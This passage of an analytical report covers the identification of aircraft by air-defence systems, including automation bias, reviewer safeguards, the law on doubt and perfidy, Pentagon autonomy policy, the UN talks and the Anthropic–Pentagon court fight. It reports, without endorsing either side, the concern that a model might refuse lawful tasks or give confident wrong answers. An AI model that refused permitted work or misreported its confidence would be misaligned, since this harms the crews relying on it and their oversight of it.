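| The reviewer judges before seeing the label | 26% of answers disagree with the label and take four more minutes to settle | 62 minutes |
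| The screen shows the raw evidence | Each case takes 30 seconds longer | 30 minutes |
| Supervisors plant test cases | One for every five real cases | 24 minutes |
| The crew holds fire unless a reviewer approves | Reviewers work as before | None, but threats have longer to approach |

The argument for having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's label is that it keeps their errors independent of the machine's. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the machine is wrong 10% of the time and the person 20%, independently. They agree on 74% of cases, and 97% of those agreed labels are right. If the person instead sees the machine's label first and adopts it without thinking half the time, they agree on 87% of cases, but only 93% of those labels are right.

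In both aircraft experiments, everyone made a judgement before seeing the label. Wrong advice misled few of the cadets who had already committed to an answer, but no group saw the label first, so we cannot tell whether the order made the difference. Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to accept a good correction. Even when people judge first, their judgement is not independent of the machine's if the object is a look-alike, because an object that resembles a target on the screen will tend to fool both.

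Raw evidence lets a reviewer notice a bad label. Aboard the Vincennes, checking the altitude figures would have shown that the report of a dive was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best protection against automation bias is design that gets people to verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. The Australian cadets could see the raw video throughout, which may be why wrong labels had so little effect, but they still shot at the camera.

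Planted test cases have the best experimental support of the four, but they may not help people find kinds of target that weren't planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters and mixed in extra images that contained a target, each followed by three seconds of feedback. In one experiment with 32 students, the share of real targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, students searched for two different letters, and when every planted image contained the same one, they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because planting a letter drew people's gaze towards shapes that resembled it.

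An air-defence unit that planted last year's decoys on its crews' screens would probably get better at spotting those particular decoys. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries already require airport software that adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. An air-defence crew that might fire at a planted track would also need software that blocks the shot.

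Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Becker and colleagues describe mixed results for adding a second reader, which reduced misses of rare targets in one study but not in another.

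Holding fire by default gives people more time, but time alone does little. Becker and colleagues list a forced delay before answering among the measures that failed to eliminate the misses. People need to use the extra seconds to get new information, such as a reply from a control centre. An order to hold fire also does not guarantee that people will obey it. The Australian cadets were under such an order, and many of them believed they had met its condition.

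The default matters most when the reviewer runs out of time. If reviews take two minutes on average and vary as in the queueing model, a reviewer with one minute for each finishes only 39% of them, even with no queue, and the default applies to the other 61%. If one in ten of the 60 objects referred each hour is a threat, holding fire by default lets through three or four threats an hour without a finished review, while firing by default sends missiles at about 33 harmless objects.

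## What law and policy require when identity is in doubt

Under the law of armed conflict, a crew that is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. This rule does not protect a friendly jet, which is a military aircraft, or stop anyone from firing at a balloon or a foam drone. Of the look-alikes in the earlier cases, the legal rules on doubt mainly protect airliners and light aircraft. Even for those, lawyers disagree about how much doubt makes it unlawful to fire.

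### The rules on doubt

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only what is military. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires attackers to "do everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

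These articles are hard to apply to an unidentified aircraft. Article 52 helps when a crew knows that an aircraft is an airliner but not whether it is carrying troops, but a crew watching a radar track usually doesn't know whether the track is an airliner. The Protocol's detailed rules also mainly protect people and objects on land. For fighting at sea and in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions".

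The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), a non-binding text by a group of experts convened by Harvard University, addresses the gap. In the experts' view, a crew must take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft is a military target, using the best means available given how immediate the threat is. The manual lists evidence that may matter, including visual identification, answers to radio warnings, transponder codes, altitude and information from air traffic control. The Vincennes's crew got the codes and the altitude wrong and could not listen to the controllers.

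More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, but customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, obliges them to distinguish civilians and take feasible precautions. It is less certain that customary law also includes the presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon used to reject a legal presumption in its law of war manual, but under the July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military target.

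No treaty expresses the required certainty as a percentage. If any doubt were enough to forbid an attack, hardly any shot at an aircraft would be lawful, because even a very good system is sometimes wrong. When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if "substantial doubt" remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the information available to the attacker made it reasonable to believe that the target was a combatant.

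The reasonable-belief standard differs from the first section's rule, which weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, that rule would let a crew fire at an aircraft with only a 10% chance of being a threat, which is hardly enough for a reasonable belief that the aircraft is military. The two standards therefore conflict most when an attack would be devastating, and the British declaration leaves a commander some room to put his own troops first.

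The default rule is stricter in peacetime. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but does not affect their rights under the UN Charter, such as self-defence. Denmark was not at war, so this rule, rather than the Protocol, covered the airliner over Borris.

### Why a decoy is lawful and a false airliner is not

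Article 37 of the Protocol lists decoys, camouflage and mock operations as lawful ruses of war. An inflatable tank or a plywood drone built to resemble a Shahed misleads the enemy about military facts. Hiding a warhead in a balloon also seems lawful, because a balloon in space has no protected status to abuse.

Perfidy means gaining an enemy's trust by falsely claiming the law's protection, intending to betray that trust. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing anyone this way. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy, as would a bomber crew that sent an airliner's transponder code to get close enough to kill. The Harvard experts, however, count sending a false military code as a permissible ruse.

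The ban on perfidy gives air-defence crews more reason to trust civilian signals. Suppose every airliner sends a civil code, and the other evidence makes an aircraft equally likely to be an airliner or a bomber. If 1% of bombers send a false civil code, an aircraft sending a civil code has about a 1% chance of being a bomber. If half of bombers do, the chance is 33%. Admiral Crowe's point that a real attacker might use a civil code is therefore strong only if attackers break the ban fairly often.

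### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". An officer could exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding where and when to switch on a system that then fires by itself. Some flexibility makes sense, because a salvo of ballistic missiles leaves less time for approval than one slow aircraft does. But the phrase sets no minimum, so a commander cannot tell from it whether ten seconds of human attention is enough.

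The testing rules are more specific and require weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The glossary lists decoys among the causes of failure. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. This resembles abstention, but a weapon that misidentified an object with high confidence would not trigger the requirement.

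A weapon cannot be tested against decoys that do not exist yet. The directive partly accounts for this by requiring developers to show that they can reprogram a system quickly, and the armed services to watch for changes that call for more testing. A modified version of an approved weapon also needs a new review if it is likely to face substantially different countermeasures from those in the earlier approval.

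Three senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Many air-defence systems are exempt, because a weapon does not need this review if an operator supervises it and it attacks only equipment, to protect a base or a crewed ship or vehicle from sudden or overwhelming attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

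An exempt system still needs realistic testing and a design that allows human judgment. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. Patriot's automatic mode, which fires unless an operator intervenes, would probably qualify because it is meant to stop missiles, even though a battery trying to stop a missile shot down Lieutenant White's jet.

The requirements of the 2023 directive may already be changing. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

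Congress has also asked for more information. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notification of waivers under the directive and adds provisions on legal reviews, according to the law database AGORA.

Military AI projects do not always follow written policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten such projects, some meant to identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on four projects reported requirements that did not match the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, new camouflage could cut a classifier's accuracy for months before anybody noticed. The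 ten come from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the survey provides examples more than a measure of how common the problem is.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

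The review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November left that question open. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee resolution the month before.

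The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, says around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A Guardian account relayed by Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* blames Russia most. It says the United States hesitated over a binding treaty, but its delegates, unlike Russia's, tried to find agreed wording.

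Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind only states that joined it, and the military powers now objecting could stay out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the private company that makes the AI model Claude, has also tried to set a limit. While negotiating a $200 million Pentagon contract, it refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic holds that present models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely by themselves. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose" and argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

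Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of certain military contracts. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation in March 2026. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled that the designation was unlawful.

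However, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the company's blacklisting on 25 September. The two courts could reach opposite results because they applied different statutes. The conservative outlet PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that Lin's case depended on a law about sabotage by adversaries. The appeals court applied a broader law covering "any person" who could disrupt a system, and the majority accepted that commanders might worry about a model that could refuse a lawful task. A dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the law.

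The president sided with the Pentagon in his June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The Pentagon reasonably worries that software might decline to answer when a crew has only a minute to decide. Anthropic worries that it might give a confident wrong answer, which would be no better for the crew. The courts ruled on procurement law and free speech, so their decisions don't show how often Claude would misidentify a target.

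### One aircraft and 60 seconds

A single case shows where several serious positions in the wider debate differ. Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a base and does not answer an IFF query. In 60 seconds it will be close enough to attack the base. The crew defending the base thinks the aircraft is as likely to be an airliner as a bomber.

The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews describes similar demands from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that would also prohibit systems people cannot meaningfully control. Their best argument is that someone who activates such a weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. That person can hardly verify a target before the software has chosen it.

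Such limits would do the most good before the 60 seconds begin. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended restricting where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, and using it only where there are no civilians. A battery that could fire automatically only when the airspace was closed would be much less likely to hit an airliner. Once the 60 seconds have begun, having an officer decide instead of software helps only if the officer can get new information. The Iranian operator in 2020 was human, but his line to the coordination centre had failed.

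Other states say that existing law is enough. They can argue that it applies to every weapon, and that a special treaty might rule out defences that save lives by reacting faster than people. The existing duty to take feasible precautions makes sense for the approaching aircraft. The crew could send another query, check the flight list and call the controllers, all within a minute.

An automatic system that fires after five seconds skips those checks. A lawyer would then have to ask whether the commander should have switched it on near an air route. Lawyers can ask this under existing law, but states have not agreed on an acceptable rate of false alarms, so the question may not be settled until after an airliner has been shot down.

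In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robot can hold fire when a frightened soldier might shoot, because it does not need to protect itself. He adds that it need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to interpret new information to fit what one already expects, and gives the Vincennes as an example. The ship's main system had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code, so software that used both might well have held fire.

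The Tornado case is a counterexample because the software itself mislabeled the aircraft. Arkin's point about self-protection also applies better to a drone than to a battery. An unmanned interceptor could spend the 60 seconds flying closer to look at the aircraft, and its owner could accept losing it. A battery can't take that risk, even if its computer has no need to protect itself, because it is guarding a base full of people.

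Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon policy analyst who told the story of the Marines and the cardboard box, is more concerned with what happens after the first mistake. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argues that when one person makes a mistake, another in the same position might choose differently, but identical machines can repeat the same error until someone stops them.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters even if the machines are better on average. Suppose 100 batteries each meet one airliner in a day. If human crews wrongly fire 2% of the time, independently of one another, they shoot down two airliners a day on average, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 29,000. If all the batteries instead run software with one shared flaw, triggered by conditions that occur on 1% of days, the average falls to one airliner a day, but each day there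 is a 1% chance of losing all 100.

A person watching the whole network could prevent most of that loss if the encounters were spread out over time. If they were spread evenly over 24 hours, one would occur about every 14 minutes, so someone who recognised the first shootdown and halted every battery within half an hour would limit the loss to about three airliners. If all the encounters came within the same minute, the halt would come too late.

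Scharre's argument is a reason to keep identical systems from all acting at once and to give somebody the authority to stop them, but it doesn't settle whether to fire at the first aircraft. People can share errors too, as the Patriot crews did when they heard one another's reports in 2003. But engineers who find a flaw in software may be able to correct it in every battery within days, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer.

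### When software only advises

A program that recommends targets to a person avoids some of the legal argument about autonomous weapons, but it still has to identify targets correctly. It uses the same measurements as a program that fires by itself, so the same decoy can fool both, and the person who approves its recommendations may have no other information.

Under Directive 3000.09, software in a semi-autonomous weapon can identify, prioritise and cue targets as long as an operator decides which ones to select. Such a weapon is exempt from the senior review. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which could leave out some planning software. CSIS argues for treating the chain of software-run steps that leads to a strike as a weapon system itself. That would bring more of the decision under review, though reviewers would still need error rates to judge it.

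Anthropic's limit concerned fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran in March 2026, according to Washington Post reporting quoted by The Week. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggests the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges that ethical guidelines are needed but does not provide them.

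A promise of human approval means little unless it specifies how much time the reviewer will have for each target. Antena 3 reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. One officer approving them in turn over 24 hours would have had at most 86 seconds for each, while 20 officers sharing the work would have had almost half an hour. Planners may also have examined many fixed targets weeks earlier, so the daily total does not show that anyone rushed.

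The table shows how a time limit affects approval. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong. A proper check takes two minutes on average, with times varying as in the previous section's queueing model. A finished check catches 90% of the wrong targets and never rejects a valid one.

| Time for each approval | Checks finished | Wrong targets approved, out of 50, if an unfinished check counts as a yes | Valid targets approved, out of 950, if it counts as a no |
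|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8% | 46 | 76 |
| 1 minute | 39% | 32 | 374 |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 9 | 872 |

If an officer has ten seconds for each decision, requiring approval prevents about four of the 50 errors. Making refusal the default would prevent nearly all of them, but it would also stop 92% of the valid strikes, so a commander in a hurry would be tempted to change the default back. The automation bias described in the previous section could make these figures worse, because a hurried officer may accept the label without starting a check.

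An officer's approval can be useful even when given in seconds, if he already knows the one fact that matters, such as that an airliner took off late. Approval also makes someone answerable for the strike, although blaming an officer for an error he had no time to find won't prevent similar errors.

A military that relies on human approval could record how long each approval took, what the officer could see and how often officers refused. A refusal rate near zero is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the software is excellent or that officers aren't checking its output. Planted test cases, like those in the previous section, could show which explanation is right.
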